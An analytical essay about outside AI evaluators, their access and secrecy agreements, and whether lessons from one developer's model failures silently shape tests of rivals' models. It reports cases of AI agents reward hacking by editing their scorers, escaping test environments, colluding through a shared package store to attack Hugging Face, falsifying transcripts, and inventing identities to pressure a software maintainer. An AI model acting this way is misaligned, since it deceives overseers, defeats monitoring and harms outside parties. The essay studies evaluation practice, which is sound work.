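# How AI evaluators carry knowledge of one developer's failures into tests of another's models

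## What outside evaluators see and what they agree to keep secret

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier systems. These developers test their own models and also let outside organisations test them. An outside evaluator may look for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, or for bad conduct, such as lying to the person who set the task. It may also check whether the developer's safeguards work. The more closely an evaluator examines a model, the more it has to agree to keep secret, and some evaluators have made such agreements with competing developers.

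After seeing one developer's system fail, an evaluator in that position can test another developer's system for the same kind of failure and never disclose where the idea came from. This practice, called silent carrying here, leaves little trace. How much an evaluator can carry depends on what it gets to see.

### The evaluators

The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on independent checks of AI companies.

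The best-known outside evaluator is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. It accepts no money from AI companies but does accept substantial free use of their models. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model works covertly against its developer's intentions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Transluce and Redwood Research, also nonprofits, study deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. Commercial evaluators include Irregular, which works on cybersecurity, and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

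The UK and US governments have their own evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI works with both under voluntary agreements, and described itself as one of the first companies to do so in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Much of this work is done by groups that work with rival developers. SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release and, as Reuters reported in October 2026, is also reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR has produced a single report in close collaboration with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

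### Five depths of access

Suppose a developer's coding agent is told to run a set of checks on some software and reports that they all passed when it never ran them. An outside evaluator's access determines whether it finds this out and how much it learns about the cause.

At the shallowest level of access, the evaluator uses the released product as any customer could. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. A patient tester can catch the coding agent in its false report this way, and can find holes in a product's defences. CAISI, for instance, found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent after getting early access to the product and then attacking the released version. But a tester with only public access can't see how the developer ran its own tests, or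 whether it softened or withheld bad results. Such a tester has little to keep secret, since anyone could have found the same thing.

With deeper access, the evaluator can query an unreleased model through an interface the developer provides, but never holds the model itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical form of third-party evaluation for frontier models so far. The model is usually a checkpoint, a snapshot that the developer saved during or after training. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it also supplies models with fewer safeguards where a test needs them, and sometimes "helpful-only" models, which answer any request however harmful. Evaluators need these models because a refusal can hide an ability. If the ordinary model declines to discuss a pathogen,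 the evaluator learns that the safeguard held once, but not how much the model could have told a person who got past it.

This level brings out both dangerous abilities and failures that the developer repairs before release. The public may never learn about those failures. If the developer trains the false reports out of its coding agent in time, only the developer and the evaluator may know that the agent made them.

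But the evaluator has to work quickly. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra but gave it four, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs twenty business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that ten to fourteen days' notice before a release is common. In that time, an evaluator can easily miss a failure that occurs once in several thousand attempts.

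The third kind of access is to the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers do not always show customers the raw version. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to it when they evaluated unreleased models, so that they could spot sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model that detects a test) and scheming, which may not be visible anywhere else. In the invented case, the reasoning might include a remark that nobody will look at the checks anyway. The evaluator would then know something about why the agent failed that it could not learn from the output alone. Reasoning can also show that a model has recognised that it is being tested. Evaluators increasingly worry about this because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass despite behaving badly at other times.

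In a methods review, an outside reviewer examines the developer's own testing instead of the model and asks whether a test measures what the developer claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, treats this as one form of confirmation. Its guidance gives the example of a biological-weapons test that may only measure general knowledge of microbiology. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for anyone to download, it trained deliberately dangerous versions to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with the models. It then spent several weeks sharing the results and training details with outside assessors, whose recommendations changed the final procedure.

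Reviews of this sort can go well beyond documents written for outsiders. For its review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, METR received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that this later review drew partly on non-public evidence it had obtained through other collaborations. So evaluators do carry knowledge from one piece of work into another, though in this case METR disclosed it and the same company seems to have been involved in both.

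A methods review finds failures of measurement. In the invented case, the reviewer might notice that the developer's honesty test never compares the agent's report with the record of what the agent ran. The Forum concedes that a review on paper cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

The deepest access is embedded work, which Charnock and colleagues define as access for independent evaluators to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of an employee who does similar risk assessments, typically from a desk in the developer's offices. In the first case, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face,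 a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood researchers went to OpenAI to work out what the agents had done. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

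Even so, an embedded evaluator can see things that no interface reveals, such as a gap in a monitor, an internal agent with wider permissions than its task requires, or an alarm that goes to an inbox nobody reads. In the invented coding agent example, the evaluator might discover that the monitor did flag the false reports, but that the flags went unaddressed for a month. Charnock and colleagues warn that people on site are also likely to come across sensitive information incidentally, and they list this among the main drawbacks of embedding.

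### The promise of secrecy

Before outside assessors receive confidential information from OpenAI, they sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which they promise not to share that information except as the contract permits. OpenAI then reviews and approves what they want to publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

Developers ask for secrecy for several reasons. Some of what an evaluator sees would help a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about training and computing power as an example of what the company considers commercially sensitive. Other information would help an attacker, since an exact account of how a safeguard failed also shows how to get around it. Some would embarrass the developer or expose it to lawsuits, a worry that Charnock and colleagues report alongside less self-interested ones. These categories overlap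 with what the public most needs to know. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks.

Brundage and colleagues describe the agreements between evaluators and developers as bespoke contracts whose terms seldom become public. OpenAI, though, has published excerpts from its own, and some of them restrict how an assessor may use information as well as whom it may tell. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". These levels also limit who inside METR knows what. They apply to METR's relationships with developers as well as to technical information, so even the fact of an engagement may not be public.

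From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside OpenAI to review its system for monitoring agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Other companies would have had very little information to help them check whether their own monitors had the same weaknesses.

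### Embedded evaluation since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access too. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator the same month. The choice was somewhat awkward because Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. At the end of the month executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

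As late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it was seeking approval over the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators, which sort them into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier, currently including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR was the only third-tier member at the time of the announcement, according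 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a report by TechCrunch. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions.

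OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with a separate task.

- Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. It will examine whether selected models could work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR has two assessments to do, one of alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) and one of monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
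- Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot from early December, with access to raw chains of thought and at least one internal-only model, whose results it may not publish.
- Goodfire, a research lab that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models while they train, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak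 to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not meet the pledge.

An evaluator's access to several developers matters more for silently carrying knowledge between them than the gaps in what it sees at each. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess alignment and monitoring inside OpenAI. Each developer knows its own failures in far more detail than METR does, but it ordinarily knows a rival's only from what the rival publishes. Reuters reported that the developers fear embedded staff could take proprietary information to competitors, and that they have discussed limits on working at two companies at once. A weakness in one company's monitoring may well exist in the other's, and METR, which has promised both companies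 secrecy, may be the only party that has seen enough of both to suspect it.

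## How a failure seen at one developer becomes a test at another

Failure knowledge is what an evaluator learned about how a system or safeguard failed at one company (the source developer), under what conditions and, if known, why. Silent carrying, in the strict sense, means using that knowledge to design a later test of another company's system (the receiving developer's) without disclosing the source.

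A test counts only if the evaluator would have built a different test, or none, without what it saw at the source developer, and if neither the receiving developer nor the public knows where the idea came from. The definition doesn't depend on motive or permission. An evaluator can carry knowledge silently even if it has forgotten where it learned it, or if its contract allows it to do so.

### From developer A to developer B

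Suppose an evaluator is testing an unreleased coding agent at developer A. The evaluator asks the agent to speed up a slow program, and a scoring program times the result. In a few runs, the agent leaves the slow program unchanged and edits the scoring program to report a better time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a real case in which OpenAI's o3 model replaced the code that judged its work with a stand-in that always reported success.

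The evaluator first has to observe the failure by reading the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did, because a high score alone looks like good work. Here the transcript shows that the agent had permission to change the scoring program and did so only after several honest attempts had failed. A's staff might add that they have seen the same thing during training.

Next, the evaluator removes details that would identify A: the company and model names, the task wording, the file names, and what the staff said about training. This leaves roughly one sentence: an agent that can edit the program that scores it may do so when honest attempts fail.

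Details that identify the developer can be removed before anyone plans a second test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes giving code names to each main AI company and each round of pre-release testing, and dividing staff into groups that see only what they need. A colleague in such an organisation could hear about a failure without learning whose model it came from. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what embedded evaluators may take off the developer's premises, which would keep logs and documents in the building but do much less to contain a finding short enough to remember.

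The evaluator then builds a test, which needs a task, an opportunity to cheat and a way to notice cheating. In one public example, *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) took programming problems from an existing collection and put agents in an environment where they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the files that tested their code. To detect cheating, the researchers used hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and language models that judged each run. The language models were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

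In the invented case, the evaluator might ask an agent to correct errors in a customer database. A checking program counts the errors that remain. The evaluator leaves this program editable and records any change to it.

An evaluator can finish all this well before developer B supplies a model. UK AISI designs its evaluations in advance, and even drafts the report, so that it can run them as soon as it gets access. Its preparatory documents include a background section relating the test to the wider literature. In such a section, an evaluator that had seen developer A's failure could cite METR's public account of o3 without mentioning A. The citation would be accurate, but the section would only partly explain where the test came from.

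When the evaluator runs the test on B's agent, B may see little of how the test works. UK AISI wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its queries, to protect the integrity of its tests. It also runs its automated tests on publicly available models for comparison with new models. If an evaluator did both, B would have little reason to think that a competitor's problem had prompted any particular test.

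Finally, the evaluator tells B that B's agent altered the checking program in, say, 6 of 200 runs, and recommends moving the program somewhere the agent can't edit it. The evaluator doesn't mention A. B probably won't find this odd, because evaluators often don't disclose their methods. UK AISI hopes to share enough for developers to trust its results and fix problems, but "without revealing our full testing methodology".

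Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a similar practice, in which an assessor sees private facts about a developer and publishes a conclusion about that developer without the facts. He distinguishes work that conceals the company's secrets from work that conceals the assessor's own, and puts METR's and UK AISI's tests for dangerous capabilities in the second group. An assessor who silently carries knowledge of a failure at developer A into a test of developer B's model conceals A's secret by keeping its own method secret. B can't see the full method, which exists because of what happened at A.

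The finding about B, though, rests on what B's own agent did, and B can read the transcripts, whereas readers of a laundered conclusion have to trust an assessor about facts they can't inspect. The finding would be just as true if A's agent had never touched its scoring program. But B doesn't learn that the same failure has turned up at two companies. Knowing this might have led it to look for a shared cause.

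### How much of the original survives

The database test keeps one feature of what happened at A and discards the rest. The evaluator could have kept more, or almost nothing.

| Level of generality | What the evaluator does at B | What it keeps from A |
|---|---|---|
| Same scenario | Sets the same speed-up task, with a timing program that the agent can edit | The task, the opportunity and the conditions |
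| Same mechanism in a new setting | Asks the agent to correct a database and leaves the checking program open to editing | The opportunity to alter the scorer |
| Wider class of behaviour | Offers several ways to raise a score without doing the work | The idea that agents exploit how they are scored |
| Closer attention | Runs its usual tests and reads the transcripts with A's failure in mind | A suspicion |

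A test of the wider class can catch failures that never happened at A. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines such a class, "evaluation-mechanic exploitation", in which agents find and target weaknesses in the task setup, the software that runs and scores the task, or the rules of the workflow to raise their scores. Suppose an agent at B never edits its scorer but has learned to write answers that the scorer misreads. It would pass the database test but could fail a test of the wider class.

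A broad test is more likely than a targeted one to miss a particular failure. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across one set of tasks. If each run independently had that chance of cheating, an evaluator that made 100 runs would have about an even chance of seeing none. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* instead ran o3 ten times on a single task where METR had already caught it cheating, and an automated judge marked all ten runs as reward hacking. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks came from different sets and ten runs is a small number, but they suggest that much of the value of knowing about a failure comes from knowing where to look for it.

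Copying the scenario exactly can give false reassurance. B may have locked its timing programs but left its database checkers open, and a clean result on the speed-up task would not reveal that. UK AISI had a similar problem in cybersecurity, where a model's performance varied so much between areas that a low score in one was a poor guide to the others.

Closer attention falls under the definition, though it hardly looks like designing a test, because what readers look for is part of any test and the failure at A has changed that. The definition is hardest to apply here, since a reader may not know whether she would have noticed the edited file without knowing about A's failure. When a test is more specific, the evaluator, and perhaps B, can see more clearly that it draws on the failure at A.

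### A design firm with many clients

Product designers also carry ideas between clients. For *Technology Brokering and Innovation in a Product Development Firm*, Hargadon and Sutton (1997) observed the design consultancy IDEO from 1994 to 1996, sitting in on meetings, following two projects and interviewing about 35 people. IDEO had worked for clients in at least 40 industries. When its designers wanted a spill-proof nozzle for a cyclist's water bottle, they remembered a shampoo bottle from an earlier project that could hang upside down without leaking.

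Hargadon and Sutton divide the process into access, acquisition, storage and retrieval. By working for many clients, the designers gain access to solutions that people in other industries haven't seen. They acquire these solutions by taking products apart and building new ones, and store them in their memories, on shelves and in a shared cabinet of interesting parts. They usually retrieve a solution by analogy, often when somebody in a brainstorming session notices that a new problem resembles an old one.

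An idea can go unused for a long time. One designer modelled a sliding computer cover on a garage door, but his project did not use it. Another team borrowed the idea and also dropped it, and a third put it into production years later. Similarly, a failure seen at one developer could go untested at another until an evaluator has a contract there and a reason to remember it.

Drawing an analogy removes many of the original details. To use a toy dragon's wing as a model for the hinge of a portable computer, a designer has to ignore the wing's size, shape and original purpose and keep the way it moves. Going from a timing program to a database checker is the same sort of step. One designer described his memory as a pile of tools and said, "I only remember the tools, not where they came from." An evaluator with a memory like his could apply a lesson from one developer to another without mentioning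 its source or meaning to hide it.

However, people who don't think about where an idea came from while they work can often reconstruct its origin when asked. With the designers' help, Hargadon and Sutton listed 30 products that used ideas from other industries and recorded where those ideas came from.

The comparison fails in two more important ways. First, evaluators carry knowledge between direct rivals. A shampoo company doesn't compete with a company that makes bottles for cyclists, so it loses nothing when those bottles stop leaking. Hargadon and Sutton mention that IDEO also moved ideas between firms in the same industry, with care over intellectual property, but they chose to study movement between industries. Second, developer A gains nothing from a test of B, and it may have good reason to keep its failure quiet. IDEO's clients benefited from what it had learned elsewhere, and at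 least one told the researchers so.

IDEO's designers also shared what they knew freely. They showed their finds at Monday meetings, emailed the whole firm for help and gained status by giving it. UK AISI, however, restricts information by role, and METR keeps some of it in internal silos. If those controls work, the person who knows about developer A's failure may be absent when colleagues plan the test for developer B. The study therefore shows how ideas spread through a firm that encouraged people to share them, but not how often evaluators carry ideas from one developer's tests to another's.

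### Two senses of "tacit"

Calling all such unstated knowledge tacit doesn't distinguish knowledge that people can't fully put into words from knowledge that they could state but don't.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote of "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. A medical student can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook but has to learn to recognise it at the bedside. In Polanyi's account, people rely on many small clues while attending to the whole they form, and lose sight of the whole if they attend to the clues instead. In an experiment he cites, people saw nonsense syllables and got an electric shock after some of them. They came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were.

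The sociologist Harry Collins found both kinds of knowledge in laboratories. A team in Moscow had reported how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating after being set in motion, and for about 20 years no Western laboratory could match its figures. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Glasgow group succeeded in 1999, after the two groups had visited each other. Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on during such visits. One is concealed knowledge, which scientists keep to themselves or journals have no room to print. The other four can go unstated even when nobody is hiding anything. The expert may not realise what the visitor needs to hear, or may be able to show something but not describe it. The expert may also pass on a habit that neither of them recognises as important, or a skill that people use without knowing how, as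 they do when they speak their native language.

In a later essay, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins classes secrets as "relational" tacit knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason" and which its holder could easily make explicit. Most test design in silent carrying is relational, because somebody must write down the task and the method for detecting cheating before a computer can run them. UK AISI documents and reviews its experiments before it runs them, and its experts write out what a correct answer must contain so that a language model can grade the answers. The evaluator in the invented case could explain in one sentence why it left the checking program editable, but it chooses not to.

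An experienced reader's suspicion is closer to what Polanyi meant. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts may slow down when an agent opens a file it doesn't seem to need, or when a score improves a little too suddenly, before she can say what bothers her. Reading A's transcripts will have sharpened that sense. She couldn't teach it to a colleague in a memo, and she might be unable to set it aside when she starts reading B's.

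A good reader might eventually turn such a suspicion into instructions for an automated judge, since Polanyi notes that people can readily observe clues once someone has identified them. Gabor and colleagues found their judges highly effective where the cheating was unambiguous, so human judgement probably matters most in less clear cases.

To an outsider, knowledge an evaluator keeps secret can look the same as knowledge the evaluator can't put into words. Collins points out that people who lack relational knowledge have to get it through contact with someone who has it, as with the deeper kinds of tacit knowledge. If B's engineers ask why the evaluator checked that particular file, "experience" might be an honest answer or a way to avoid mentioning A. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that secrets deserve more attention than Collins gives them because they show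 how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be.

### What silent carrying is not

METR published what it saw o3 do and named the model. Every developer could then learn of the failure and its source at the same time, and an outsider could reproduce the finding and try changes to the instructions. An evaluator can openly apply a lesson from one developer's model to another's by publishing the failure first, then citing that publication when it tests the second model.

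The evaluator could also warn B directly, without naming A, that agents sometimes rewrite their scorers. B would then know what to look for and could check internal systems that the evaluator will never see. If the evaluator tests for the problem without giving this warning, B learns only how its own system did on the test.

Releasing a test lets anyone run it. Gabor and colleagues put the code for *EvilGenie* online. They saw misaligned behaviour by three rival companies' coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, and explicit reward hacking by the first two. But if a secret failure at developer A inspired a public test and the evaluator released it without saying so, the evaluator would still be carrying that knowledge silently when it ran the test on developer B's model.

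When an engineer leaves A to work for B, knowledge of the failure reaches B without an evaluator. B gets everything the engineer knows about the failure, including the fixes A tried. Charnock and colleagues propose cooling-off periods, during which a person may not work for a competitor, as one protection against embedded staff taking information with them. A person might also leave one evaluator for another and build the test there. The second evaluator never saw A's system, so this case falls outside the definition, although the result for B may be the same.

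Independent invention is the hardest case to tell apart from knowledge carried over from A. Since METR's post of June 2025 at the latest, anyone could have thought of testing whether agents tamper with their scorers, and both *EvilGenie* and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* test for reward hacking. An evaluator that has never worked with A could arrive at the database test by reading the post and these papers. The two cases differ only in the test's history, specifically in whether the evaluator would have built this test at this time without having seen A's agent. Often the evaluator will have both seen the agent and read the papers, and seeing the agent will be only part of why it built the test.

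### Borderline cases

Suppose the evaluator already had the database test before it went to A and usually ran it 20 times. After seeing A's agent cheat, it runs the test 500 times on B's. This is a case of silent carrying. Nothing in the task comes from A, but the number of runs does, and that number is part of the test's design. If B's agent cheats in 0.7% of runs, again assuming the runs are independent, 20 runs have about a 13% chance of catching it at least once, and 500 runs have about a 97% chance.

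The evaluator might tell B, "We have seen this elsewhere", and refuse to say where. Strictly, that still counts, because the source is undisclosed. But B now knows that another system has had the same problem, which may be more useful than knowing whose it was. B may also be able to guess the source, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

If the evaluator found the failure in a product that A had already released, it could use the lesson to test another developer's model without saying where the lesson came from. The omission would matter little, since any customer could have found the same failure.

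A developer may later publish a failure that an evaluator first saw in secret. Suppose the evaluator sees A's agent cheat in March and tests B for it in May, and A publishes an account in June. The May test was silent carrying, and A's later publication doesn't change that. If the evaluator designs a new test in July from the published account and cites it, it is doing what any reader could do. But suppose A's account leaves out that the agent cheated only after honest attempts had failed, and the evaluator makes its July task unusually hard because it knows this. The evaluator then cites A for the failure but silently carries its knowledge of what led to it.

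## What the public record shows

There appears to be no publicly known case of an evaluator silently carrying knowledge of one AI developer's failures into tests of another's models. That is only weak evidence that it never happens, because a successful case would leave almost no trace. The developer being tested sees only a test and a result, and the source developer sees nothing unless it reads about a rival's model failing in a familiar way. A leak, a lawsuit or a careless remark could expose a case, but none of these is likely when the knowledge amounts to one sentence about agents that edit their scorers.

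The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that evaluators do not silently carry lessons from one developer to another, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that evaluators do this routinely and that they never do it. Suppose also that if they did it routinely, there would be a 5% chance of a public case by now. Having found none, this person should lower the probability that evaluators do it routinely from 50% to about 49%.

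The existing evidence is indirect. It can show that an evaluator had the opportunity to use knowledge of one developer's failures when testing another's models, or that people can turn a known failure into a working test. Research on financial auditors adds some measurements from a different profession.

### METR's opportunities

METR has probably had more chances than any other evaluator outside government to carry knowledge from tests of one developer's models into tests of another's. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the companies' involvement.

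In early 2026 METR also began to collect failures directly for its first Frontier Risk Report. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it compiled incidents in which agents had knowingly gone beyond what their users wanted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 of these incidents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover tracks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some incidents came from public documents such as the system cards that developers publish with new models, some from cheating in METR's own tests, and others from companies' private reports to METR.

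Those private reports are the clearest public sign that one evaluator knew about competing developers' failures at the same time. But METR published the incidents on an interactive chart with details of each, so at least part of what the companies had told it in confidence became available to everyone. The only private knowledge METR could bring to tests of other developers' models was what it had learned beyond the chart.

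METR may also be less inclined than other evaluators to build a test from knowledge of another developer's failures. When it judged whether agents would attempt something harmful, it put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misconduct or on benchmarks of how readily models misbehave. It might instead use a failure at one company mainly as something to look for in another company's logs, which would be even harder to trace than a new test.

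METR also used a questionnaire from the joint exercise in its work with a single developer. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. The materials OpenAI supplied included updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire METR had used for the Frontier Risk Report. METR disclosed this, and there is no sign that it changed any question because of Google's or Meta's answers, though an outsider could not tell if it had.

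METR's next investigation examined a single failure in much more depth. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Many of the agents, usually ones mistakenly given an impossible hacking task, looked for a way to cheat and found that they could communicate through a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and managed it on a small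 scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

METR has published the main lesson an evaluator could carry into other tests, which is that agents that share a service may work together to cheat when they face an unsolvable task. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI let them print thirty, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. The unpublished knowledge they could still carry is therefore probably detail that a test designer might find very useful, such as how an agent's reasoning ran just before it began to cheat.

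METR soon had reason to look for similar behaviour at a competitor, Anthropic, which had found that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

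| 2026 | METR's work | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February to March | First joint risk assessment, including privately reported incidents | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| 26 June | Publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| 29 July to 16 August | Spends six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| 26 August | Publishes its findings on the attack | OpenAI |
| 9 September | Anthropic announces METR's investigation of its incidents | Anthropic |
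| 22 September | Publishes a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| 20 October | Publishes a review of the risk report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings | Anthropic |
| 5 November | Publishes a review of the risk report's section on automated research | Anthropic |

According to METR's list of publications, its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 came out less than four weeks after its findings about OpenAI's agents. METR had ample opportunity to use what it saw at OpenAI, but the dates don't establish that this changed what it tried on Claude. The order of events would be the same if METR had settled every test in the spring.

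It would be strange if investigators arrived at Anthropic without OpenAI's agents in mind. Anthropic's assessment already states that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. METR had reported both behaviors in OpenAI's agents two weeks earlier, and they were among its most striking findings. That report may have prompted Anthropic to address both points, though a careful investigator might have raised them anyway.

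### The UK institute's July runs

In the same month as the Hugging Face attack, UK AISI gave AI agents a difficult hacking task with access to the open internet. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In a number of runs, the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. Some agents then targeted real people and organisations. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left.

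UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes this test as a routine evaluation, intended to compare an existing cyber range (a simulated network for agents to attack) with a new one. The misleading prompts were a configuration error. An outsider could easily mistake the test for one modelled on OpenAI's failure, because it has a seemingly impossible task, a route to the internet and agents that help each other. UK AISI mentions the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only alongside its own, as signs of the same shift in risk.

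The way UK AISI discovered the behaviour also supports its account. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. UK AISI had no monitoring built to watch the agents' internet traffic as they worked. An evaluator looking for a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would presumably have watched that traffic.

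UK AISI made 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the two models. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents picked up what earlier ones had left.

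UK AISI published its account on 4 August, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing firm disclosed similar cases the same day. Two outside testers had similar findings about the same two developers' models within weeks of the OpenAI incident. At UK AISI, at least, this doesn't seem to have happened because of a lesson from OpenAI. Anyone searching for silent carrying by looking for similar tests with suspicious timing would have strongly suspected the July runs, apparently wrongly.

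### Anthropic's imitation of the Hugging Face attack

Anthropic deliberately and publicly used OpenAI's failure to check its own models. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that Claude, "like the OpenAI models that accessed Hugging Face", had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. It found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and scanning those revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside contractor, so the fault lay partly in something developers can share. However, Anthropic learned of OpenAI's failure through public disclosure, not through an evaluator.

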